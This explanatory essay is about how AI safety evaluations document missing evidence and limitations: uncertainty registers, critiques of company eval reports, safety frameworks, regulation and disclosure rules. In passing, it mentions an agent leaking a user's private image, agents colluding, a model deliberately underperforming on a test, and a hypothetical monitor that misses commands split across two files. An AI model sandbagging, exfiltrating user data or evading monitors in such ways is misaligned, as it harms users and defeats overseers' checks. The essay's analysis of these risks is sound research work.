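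Between submission and publication, the average number of limitation sentences rose from 2.48 to 3.87, an increase of 1.39 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.76), while the caution score hardly changed. Of the 446 manuscripts, 202 (45%) mentioned no limitation at submission. After peer review, 63 of these mentioned at least one, and the other 139 (69% of the 202) still mentioned none.

Referees and editors therefore seem to get authors to admit more limitations, although the study had no comparison group and some authors might have added them without being asked. The wording of the claims did not change, which is less encouraging, because an extra limitation should make some claim narrower or more tentative unless the authors had already allowed for it. If authors add a limitation to the discussion but leave the conclusion unchanged, people who read only the conclusion gain nothing from it. The software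 could not detect whether the added limitations were important, or whether a claim had become narrower without becoming more hesitant.

The sample also contains only published trials, so it would exclude any manuscripts that referees rejected because the authors were frank about their weaknesses. The study therefore cannot show whether candour makes rejection more likely, and the NeurIPS promise remains untested in medicine as well.

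## Who records the evidence that developers leave out?

Referees can press authors to be more candid, but authors still write their own limitations, and 139 of those medical trials were published without any. AI developers' lists likewise contain only what the developers noticed and chose to publish, so some outsiders have made their own lists by comparing the public record with an idea of what it should contain. These outsiders often cannot tell whether evidence does not exist or they failed to find it.

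### Gaps that belong to the whole field

The broadest such list is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. Over 100 experts contributed, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the introduction, each section identifies "evidence gaps". In the sections on unreliable systems, loss of control and jobs, the gaps come after developments since the previous edition and before possible remedies.

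This order suits the intended readers, policymakers who face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. A policymaker who knows which evidence is missing can ask whether it is likely to arrive soon enough to wait for.

The section on reliability shows what the passages record. It explains that because AI agents act on their own, they can do damage before a person has a chance to step in. One agent, for example, exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. The passage on evidence gaps then makes four main points:

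- Researchers have carried out few systematic evaluations of agents' reliability, and they have no standard method.
- Some failures, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use, so tests before release are not enough.
- Earlier research covers agents in conventional software, and it is unclear how much of it applies to agents built on language models.
- Some researchers fear that groups of agents will collude or all fail in the same way, but there is little empirical evidence about this.

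Researchers could close the first gap by agreeing on a set of tests. Nobody can fully close the second before a release, because the evidence comes from use. Bengio and colleagues name three projects that address the gaps, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, but don't say which project addresses which gap. The US project tests whether attackers can hijack an agent, although their section is otherwise about failures that nobody intended.

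Other areas lack different kinds of evidence. Data on who uses AI at work are scarce, so most studies of AI and jobs rely on "exposure", an estimate of how far AI could perform or assist with the tasks in an occupation. It is also hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before governments should require safeguards. More data alone will not settle this, because the answer partly depends on how much risk people will tolerate.

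The passages are in running prose and do not give a status or a responsible person for each gap, so they resemble a limitations section more than a register. A reader will have to compare editions to find out which gaps have closed. The passages describe the state of research rather than any one company's claims, but a reader can still use them to question a company. If it calls its agent reliable, for example, the reader can ask how it looked for failures that appear only in real use. The answers may change quickly. The evidence in the 2026 edition stops at December 2025, so it does not cover the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

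### Counting empty fields

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, look for gaps in individual test results, and they use software to do it. Their public website had gathered 101,955 results by June 2026, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It works in four steps:

1. The software collects test results from Every Eval Ever, a community database. Descriptions of benchmarks come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to draft a card from a benchmark's paper and online files. Two public catalogues supply details of the models.
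2. It matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".
3. It links each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it.
4. It looks for blank fields and conflicting scores, and shows them next to the result.

To decide which fields a good record needs, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI systems and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed people who run evaluations or use the results. They left out steps that rarely leave a published trace, such as pilot runs, which reduced the list to 28 fields. Each field gets a score *s*, which is 0 if it is blank and 1 if it is filled. A field with several parts gets a fraction, so two parts out of four score 0.5. The completeness of a benchmark's documentation is the average:

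completeness = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₂₈) / 28

MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, has 26 of 28 fields filled, or 93%. No benchmark can currently score higher, because two fields are blank for all of them: a link to a plan registered in advance, and a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained. The median benchmark has only three fields filled, or 10.7%.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that benchmark documentation is thin, but their median documentation score depends heavily on where their records come from. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the 118 benchmarks for which the database has GPT-5 results, the 64 with a card score 93% for documentation and the rest score 11%. If that pattern holds across all 635, the median is low because two thirds of the benchmarks have no card. Generating about 110 more cards could raise it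 to around 93%, even if the benchmarks' creators had published nothing new.

Rerunning an ordinary test requires knowing at least the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. At least one required setting is missing for 96.5% of the results. For 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark, the database has results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' records contain 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' contain none.

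A field may be blank because the testers never recorded the setting, because they published it somewhere the database does not cover, or because someone lost it when copying a score from a leaderboard. The website's version for policymakers does not distinguish between these cases. If the settings are missing, it displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The software can establish only that the database has no record of how the model was prompted.

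Comparing scores from different organisations reveals weaknesses that no single report would list. Several organisations had reported the same measurement for the same model in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. For example, Hugging Face reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% for the model listed as Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, reported 61.8%. They may have tested different models, however, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party.

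Reuel and colleagues warn that a completeness score measures documentation, not the rigour of the test. A benchmark with badly chosen questions can still have every field filled in. A field also counts as filled when the entry is accurate but leaves out the most important point. They fear "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, so they give no grades or pass marks, though they admit they cannot fully prevent this misreading.

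### Results without an argument

A developer can also document a test fully without explaining why the results support its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) made this objection to reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices. He announced a second site, to analyse the companies' tests, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, and said there that it was roughly the only such analysis he knew of.

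His first example is o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI concluded that o3 could not yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put it in the company's "high" risk category. But it said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, the point where scores are too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 equalled or clearly beat human experts.

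Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to show that o3 had the dangerous ability, and that they certainly did not rule it out. OpenAI had not explained how it reached the opposite conclusion, how it used test scores to judge how much the model would really help a novice, or what result would have changed its mind. The same evidence is missing from the invented register of hacking exercises, where nobody knew how many exercises a model would have to solve to show that it could help a beginner. Unlike OpenAI, the invented developer had recorded the gap.

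OpenAI may have had a good argument, since a model can beat experts at written questions and still be a poor guide for a beginner in a laboratory. A commenter on the post offered a similar defence of high thresholds, saying that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, and so reveal little about how useful a model is in practice. But if that is true, the tests also cannot have been the main reason for believing that o3 was safe, and OpenAI should have explained what the main reason was.

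His other examples include a caveat that Anthropic left out of a later report. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that a biology test called LAB-Bench was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it neither repeated the caveat nor mentioned the earlier statement. A maintained register would have kept the caveat listed until someone closed the entry and gave a reason.

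Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly, and that they published too little for outsiders to judge by how much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of another research test, on which METR had previously measured 0.51. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because the public record was too thin for a systematic analysis. They show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. In the same post, he noted that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not share the results.

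No one commenting under the post claimed to speak for any of the companies. But the companies' claims soon changed. By late August, Stein-Perlman wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models *might* have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies were not replying to him, and the change doesn't prove that OpenAI had been wrong about o3, since the newer models were more capable. But a company that no longer claims its model is too weak to be dangerous has to show that its safeguards work, so readers should look for evidence of that.

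Evidence too weak to show whether a model is dangerous can justify precautions but not reassurance. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, another outside review, finds that benchmarks account for about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It also finds that public benchmarks saturate quickly and that it is unclear what high scores mean for risk. Despite this uncertainty, it considers Anthropic largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards.

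### Missing promises

Outsiders have also examined what companies promise to do. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, assessed the 12 that had appeared in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They took their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, supported each score with a quotation and a reason, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

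Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that describe an ideal, so low scores are unsurprising in a young industry. They calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. The table compares this "peer ceiling" with the median in each of the four areas they assessed.

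| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% | No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | For loss of control, companies mostly described research still to be done |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | Seven of the 12 scored 0% on involving internal auditors |

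The gap between the median score and the score for the best practices combined is largest in governance, where companies could copy what others already do. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 28%, so a company that wanted to do better would have few examples to follow.

A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the practice, but the company may still follow it and may have published the results elsewhere. In a 2022 paper, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has specified in advance. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from such a paper whether a company still followed the practice, so they counted only what was in the frameworks. A company can also make a commitment and not publish the evidence. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok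 4 without a model card.

The choice of documents can change a company's position considerably. Google DeepMind scored 20% both in this assessment and in Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which considers much more than frameworks, but Meta scored 21% here and 5% in AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues warn that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a company could get credit for setting a danger threshold that was far too high. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

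A company that promised to run a test is more likely to have run it, so if it reports no result, it is more likely to have withheld one. But a missing result is not evidence that the model is safe, whether or not the company promised the test.

Companies rarely explain why their frameworks leave out certain risks. Cohere, however, says it excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because the research on whether AI could cause such harm is immature and often doesn't explain clearly how the harm would happen. Stating this reason lets readers dispute it. A shortage of good research leaves the risk uncertain but doesn't show that it is small.

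Developers also revise their frameworks, and readers may not notice what was removed. A draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version. Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Their own scores are also dated, because Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored at 34% with a new one in February 2026.

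### What developers have to disclose

Critics and assessors such as Stein-Perlman and SaferAI choose their own criteria, so a developer may learn those criteria only after publishing. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives developers a voluntary checklist beforehand. Its first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. The checklist includes reporting which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion, which Stein-Perlman could not find in OpenAI's report on o3. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The developers wrote those reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison can serve as a baseline for later reports but does not show whether anyone follows the standard.

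The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers to assess and reduce the risks from models that pose a "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other appropriate means. Those that sign must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The law firm BCLP says in its summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that the report has to describe how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks.

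The Code imposes no general duty to list missing evidence, but its rules for this report come close. The developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model. In safety-case terms, it must disclose some of its defeaters. But a developer could meet these requirements without listing the tests it skipped. The report goes to the AI Office, so a regulator may learn of weaknesses that outside critics never see.

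The AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them by demanding information, inspecting models or ordering recalls until 2 August 2026. So by late 2026 it had had little time to establish what counts as an adequate account of uncertainty.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to commission an independent audit or to list weaknesses or missing tests. A developer that removes sensitive passages from a published document must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why. This rule resembles the first two tests that METR applied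 to Anthropic's redactions, and like them it covers only what the developer wrote down and then removed.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because a vague promise is harder to break than a specific one, the fines may discourage companies from making the detailed commitments that would earn them a higher score.

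## How common is the practice, and how does it fail?

Neither California nor the EU requires developers to keep a register of weaknesses, so its use depends mostly on researchers' habits. Nobody appears to have counted registers across AI safety. Navaie looked for them in eight papers, and two much larger reviews of benchmarks counted related practices, such as telling readers which risks a test leaves out. The three studies suggest that researchers often admit doubt in general terms but itemise or measure it much less often.

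### Navaie's two small samples

Navaie has registered a plan to code at least 30 randomly chosen alignment papers, with two people reading each. So far he has published only a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone and does not name.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk in substance | 9 | 59.6 to 98.2% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8 to 68.7% |
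| Meets the marker for transparency | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4% |
| Meets the marker for complete reporting | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0 to 27.8% |

Navaie deliberately set a low bar for limitations, accepting any substantive discussion beyond boilerplate, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Four papers reported worst-case results: the three on red-teaming and the one on robustness, all of which study attacks on models. None of the six papers on training from human feedback or on models' internal workings reported any.

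Navaie audited eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. He scored each paper from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met) on each of the eight principles in his proposed Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment. All eight papers scored 0 for structured accounting of uncertainty.

This is thin evidence. Navaie chose the papers for variety rather than at random. A second coder scored three of them and agreed with the first on 83% of the 24 scores, but Navaie discloses that the audit was in-house. Even in a random sample, zero out of eight would be compatible with a true share as high as 32%. The papers also predate the most detailed registers, such as Pinto's threat table and METR's list of uncertainties, both from 2026, so the audit cannot show what researchers do now.

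Navaie thinks the two results fit together because authors admit limitations in prose but rarely turn them into a structured record. But under his scoring rules, a paper that discusses its uncertainties in ordinary prose should score 1, and a paper with nothing beyond generic limitations should score 0. If nine of the ten pilot papers went beyond boilerplate, several of the eight audited papers might be expected to score 1. Both results may still be right, because the samples differ and coders had to choose the lower score when in doubt. But a stricter reading in the audit may explain part of the contrast.

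Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but his table shows 0.75 for the papers on human feedback and 1.00 for two other groups. A paper can score 1 with only strong checks by its own team, so these figures don't show that outsiders checked anything.

### What Navaie's code would require

A paper scores 2 for uncertainty only if it has a register that lists its assumptions, its known unknowns and the ways its claim or system could fail. For the invented hacking test, an assumption might be that attackers use the model as released. A known unknown is how many solved exercises amount to real help, and a possible failure is that the model underperformed on purpose.

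The authors must also state the risk that remains and name findings that would prove them wrong, such as a supervised trial in which novices using the model break into a network. Where possible, they must test how much the conclusion changes when an assumption changes, or check whether events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. They must update the register as evidence arrives. But Navaie does not ask for the direction of each error or the status of each entry, so a register could earn full marks even if readers could not tell which doubts the authors had resolved.

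The obligations grow with the stakes:

| Tier | Kind of claim | Minimum obligations |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Early ideas | Label conjectures, keep a simple register, disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Experimental claims that steer research | Fix a plan in advance, report failed and null results, publish what others need to replicate the work |
| T2 | Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Independent replication or hostile testing, a red-team report, an uncertainty audit, rules for withholding material |
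| T3 | Claims that justify deployment or a government decision | The whole code, unless a documented hazard justifies an exception |

Navaie lists the simple register at T0 but not at T1, presumably because each tier builds on the one below, though he doesn't say so. His audit scored every paper on all eight principles, regardless of tier, so some of the zeros may belong to papers that would have needed only a simple register.

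Navaie intends the code to make claims easier to check, not to certify that a system is safe. He expects few companies to adopt it alone, because they would bear the cost of documentation and hostile testing while their competitors did not. He suggests that conferences make registers a condition of acceptance for T2 and T3 claims, and that funders reserve 5 to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent results. He also wants small research groups to get financial and technical help, since the extra work could otherwise favour large companies.

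### What larger reviews found in benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 198 (94%) acknowledged some uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, but only 72 (34%) documented their blind spots. A jailbreak benchmark might test single requests and leave out attackers who gradually get past a model's safeguards over a long conversation. Documenting this gap helps developers avoid reading a good score as a general assurance of safety.

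That gap is common. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 used isolated, single-turn exchanges. Only 72 had any documented blind spots, so at least 71 of the single-turn benchmarks had none documented. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of the 210 as tests for known risks with predetermined triggers, and just two as searches for wholly unforeseen risks.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, on safety and many other subjects. They looked at construct validity, or whether a test measures what its authors say it measures. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of it, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

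One of their examples shows how easily authors can miss such a weakness. A benchmark might reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners would have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A reader could not tell this from the questions alone.

Bean and colleagues mostly judged the benchmarks' design and did not count how many authors admitted each flaw. Their study therefore shows that the benchmarks had many flaws, but not how many went unadmitted. Their sample excludes benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (a score of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They propose a checklist on which authors explain every item they skip, which would come close to a register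 of missing evidence.

### Box-ticking and the Nimrod safety case

Checklists and registers can become a formality. A well-known warning comes from safety cases in British military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review*.

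In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as a "tickbox" exercise. According to his summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes him calling the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures properly.

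The comparison with AI registers is loose, because the Nimrod file was an unfinished hazard analysis and not a published list of admitted weaknesses. But the file shows that engineers can fill in a status column without finishing the work it describes. The "safe anyway" assumption has a counterpart in AI. When METR reviewed Anthropic's models, it relied partly on months of public use without major incidents. Such a record is evidence of safety, but it doesn't predict rare disasters well. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* relays the inquiry's point that, judged by past incidents alone, the Challenger space shuttle and the Piper Alpha oil platform could have been considered safe the day before each disaster.

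Navaie accepts that any checklist can turn into a ritual, and proposes seven measures against it:

- Conferences and funders check a random sample of papers against the data and code that the authors say they released, and publish the overall results.
- A lottery selects a fixed share of T2 and T3 claims for outside replication or attack.
- Authors publish a digital fingerprint of each important file, so that later changes are detectable.
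- Anyone can report errors in public, and the authors' replies stay on record.
- Whoever withholds material logs what it is, why they withheld it, who may see it and when they will reconsider.
- Red-team reports state the threat, the limits on the attackers and what counted as success, and include a public summary.
- Authors disclose any access to models, computing power or tools that an outside replicator would lack.

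How well the random checks deter anyone depends on a simple calculation. Let *a* be the chance that a paper is in the sample, *d* the chance that the auditor recognises an empty register, *F* the cost of exposure to the authors, and *C* what they save by not doing the work. Box-ticking stops paying when:

*a* × *d* × *F* > *C*

If auditors check one paper in ten and recognise half of the empty registers, the penalty for exposure has to be 20 times what the authors saved. The share they recognise, *d*, is probably the hardest to raise. Navaie points out that a register with no failure modes would be an obvious red flag, but one with 20 harmless failure modes would not be. *Evaluation Cards* warns that a poor test can still have complete documentation.

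The lottery is the strongest of the seven because it tests the claim itself rather than the paperwork. Navaie says it would stop laboratories from avoiding scrutiny by presenting their strongest claims as lower-tier ones. But only T2 and T3 claims enter the draw, so a laboratory could still avoid it by labelling a safety claim T1. To prevent this, someone other than the authors would have to assign the tier.

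He concedes that rich organisations could still produce convincing but hollow records. A further defence is for outsiders to write a counter-case, as they did for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which calls this a powerful way to counter the confirmation bias of those who wrote the safety case. A register full of harmless entries helps these outsiders little, and they have to look for the serious flaws themselves.

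### Lists that bury the serious flaw

An honest and complete list may still mislead by its length. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* repeats Haddon-Cave's criticisms of a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, including their bureaucratic length, obscure language and failure to concentrate on the major hazards.

Authors can hide a serious flaw in a register by listing many trivial ones alongside it. If a register has 60 entries in no particular order and each takes ten minutes to check, a reviewer with two hours can check 12 of them. If one entry is fatal to the main claim, the reviewer has a 20% chance of reaching it, and each trivial entry added to the register lowers that chance.

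Developers could rank the entries by how much each affects the conclusion. In the invented register, the developer put the missing evidence about novices last, but it should come first because nobody can interpret the score without it.

Authors have a reason to place an embarrassing flaw in the middle of the list, so reviewers need their own ranking. The two rankings can agree only if authors and reviewers share some idea of severity, which is rare even in safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

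Authors can put the few entries that could change the conclusion on the first page and the rest in an appendix. This is better than shortening the list, because a minor entry may become important when someone reuses the test for another purpose.

### Admission in place of repair

Authors may also admit a weakness they could have fixed. Yu and colleagues discuss AIR 2024, a benchmark of whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies. The benchmark reports a refusal rate of 89% with no margin of error. If that figure came from 500 prompts, the 95% confidence interval from sampling error alone would be about 86% to 92%. Calculating this interval takes a few lines of code, which is little more work than writing a disclaimer that "results may vary" and much more useful.

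Other repairs, such as running a test repeatedly or rewording its prompts, take more computing time, and Yu and colleagues found only limited work of this kind. A developer with a release date may reasonably accept a small doubt, but it may then accept the same doubt at every release until nobody notices it. Navaie cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on "normalisation of deviance" in the Challenger launch decision. He describes this as people dismissing anomalies as long as nothing visibly breaks.

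Disclosing a weakness without fixing it can be defensible. Some weaknesses can't be repaired yet, and requiring authors to fix everything they disclose would encourage them to disclose less. An unrepaired weakness is also safer when readers know about it. But disclosure is defensible only if the developer also changes something else, usually the claim. Otherwise the developer gets credit for honesty while keeping a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

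Yu and colleagues suggest a way to attach consequences to admitting a weakness. Developers could treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound and multiply it by a factor that allows for gaps in the test, just as engineers and toxicologists often add a safety margin for what they do not know. If a model fails 2% of the time and the factor is five, the developer would have to plan for a 10% failure rate. Closing a gap would reduce the factor, so the developer would have a reason to close it.

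Nobody knows the right factor, though, and a committee could pick one that leaves every product below the limit. Yu and colleagues warn that such margins could become standard too early or serve as "compliance theater". An expiry date may be easier to enforce. If the developer has not run a missing test by the date in the register, the claim that depends on that test lapses.

### Weaknesses too dangerous or confidential to publish

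Sometimes a full description of a weakness would help attackers. Suppose a monitor checks an AI agent's commands and misses any that the agent splits across two files. An entry that explains the trick also teaches it. Navaie proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder", with a summary of the uncertainty register at the most open level:

| Level | What happens to the material |
|---|---|
| L0 | The authors publish it. |
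| L1 | They publish it without the dangerous details and log the reasons. |
| L2 | They show it to vetted outsiders under agreed terms. |
| L3 | They announce that it exists and why they are holding it back, and release it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists. |

At level L1, the entry about the monitor could read: "The monitor misses one known method of disguising commands. It caught 60 of 100 attempts. This makes the system look safer than it is. A fix is due in June." This lets readers judge how far to discount the safety claim while revealing to attackers only that some method exists. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial protocols and side-effect data.

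He also proposes that a committee of the lead researcher, an unaffiliated safety reviewer and at least one outside expert make the decision. The committee records who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies and when to reconsider. Its members sign a public log that names the kinds of material withheld. Anyone may challenge a restriction, which is then reviewed by a second committee, at least half of whose members are new. For claims that justify deployment, the committee must be a permanent body that keeps minutes.

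A public log would cover more than METR's tests of a redaction, because it could also list a test result that never appeared in any draft. But it could list only material that the laboratory refers to the committee. Navaie does not say who appoints the committee's members, and the lead researcher, who has the most to lose from publication, is one of them.

The procedure handles trade secrets badly. The ladder is supposed to cover them, but the committee's questions are all about misuse, so they would not have helped anyone judge the passages that Anthropic cut from its Opus 4.6 report to protect intellectual property. The best answer may be level L2, with outside reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement and then say publicly whether the secret material supports the claim, though readers would still have to trust the reviewers.

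### Doubt as a reason to wait

People who oppose a rule can quote a register too. A lobbyist could cite the entry "nobody knows how many solved exercises amount to real help for a novice" and argue that governments should wait for an answer. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for "evidence-based policy" served to play down urgency, delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

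Tobacco is the clearest precedent because the companies had the evidence they said was lacking. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the first American regulation came in 1966 and required only a one-line warning on the packet. Internal documents later showed that the companies' own research had confirmed the harm while they campaigned to undermine that evidence. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

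The analogy has limits, some of which Hiscott acknowledges. Several leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their products, although she suggests that a cynic might see this as an attempt to influence how they are regulated. Smoking had already killed many people by 1965, whereas several of the gravest AI risks are predictions, so someone who asks for better evidence about them may be sincere. Rules based on a mistaken prediction can also do harm, which is the other half of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

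Some scholars fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence cited in public comments on proposed American AI policy and found no support for this concern. Businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters or cite formal literature at higher rates, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations. The study covers only formal comments, so it cannot show what companies say to officials in private.

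Casper and colleagues argue that regulation should first help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they list 15 policy goals for doing so. Hiscott similarly recommends that developers register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor effects after release. She calls these process rules. Like nutrition labels on food, they burden companies less than rules about what companies may sell, such as bans on ingredients. Process rules would also produce the evidence that sceptics of regulation ask for.

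Process rules can also become a way to delay if each round of evidence leads only to a request for more. A register makes this easier to detect when its entries name who can run the missing test and by what date. A company that opposes a new rule for lack of evidence has a weak argument if it could have run the test and didn't. Readers should also check which claim the gap affects. Officials in the tobacco debate had to show that cigarettes were harmful, but a developer who claims that a model is safe has to support that claim, so missing evidence in its register is a reason to doubt the claim.

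### Does a register improve decisions?

No study appears to have shown that keeping a register leads to better decisions or safer AI systems. Navaie describes his code as "a well-specified proposal", not a validated intervention. The audit shows only that people can apply his scoring rules.

Indirect evidence from medicine is discouraging. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* reports a randomised trial in which a large international group of clinicians read abstracts of published reviews with or without a limitations section. The section had no effect on how they interpreted the results. Their confidence was low on average, which may have left little room for it to fall. A short section in an abstract is also very different from an itemised register that shows the size of each error, so the trial is a reason for caution about registers but doesn't show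 that they fail.

Navaie proposes four stages of research. In the first, more coders would rescore the same eight papers. In the second, two independent coders would score a random sample of at least 30. In the third, researchers would match papers that follow practices from the code with similar papers that do not, and compare how often other teams replicate the results, how often authors correct errors, and whether later work successfully challenges or extends the evidence.

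The last stage is a comparative trial. A conference, funder or laboratory would impose the code on one group of projects, while a control group continued under existing rules. The researchers would register the protocol, the sampling method and the analysis plan before they started.

Navaie expects the third and fourth stages to provide causal evidence, but the matched comparison probably cannot. Careful researchers are more likely both to keep registers and to get results that others can replicate, so the registers themselves might not improve replication. The trial has a similar problem unless the organisers assign projects to the two groups at random, which Navaie does not specify. It would also test all eight principles together. If the group following the principles did better, nobody could tell whether the registers, the hostile testing or the release of data had helped.

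A trial would also need to be large. Reliably detecting an increase in successful replications from 50% to 60% would require nearly 400 papers in each group, and someone would have to try to replicate every one.

A smaller experiment could test registers separately. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in a safety evaluation, give the evaluation to several hundred reviewers, and ask each whether the developer should release the model. Half the reviewers would also receive a register that discloses the flaw. The register could list the flaw first for some of them and fortieth for others. This experiment would measure the effect of registers on decisions but not on safety, and the reviewers would know that no real release depended on their answers.
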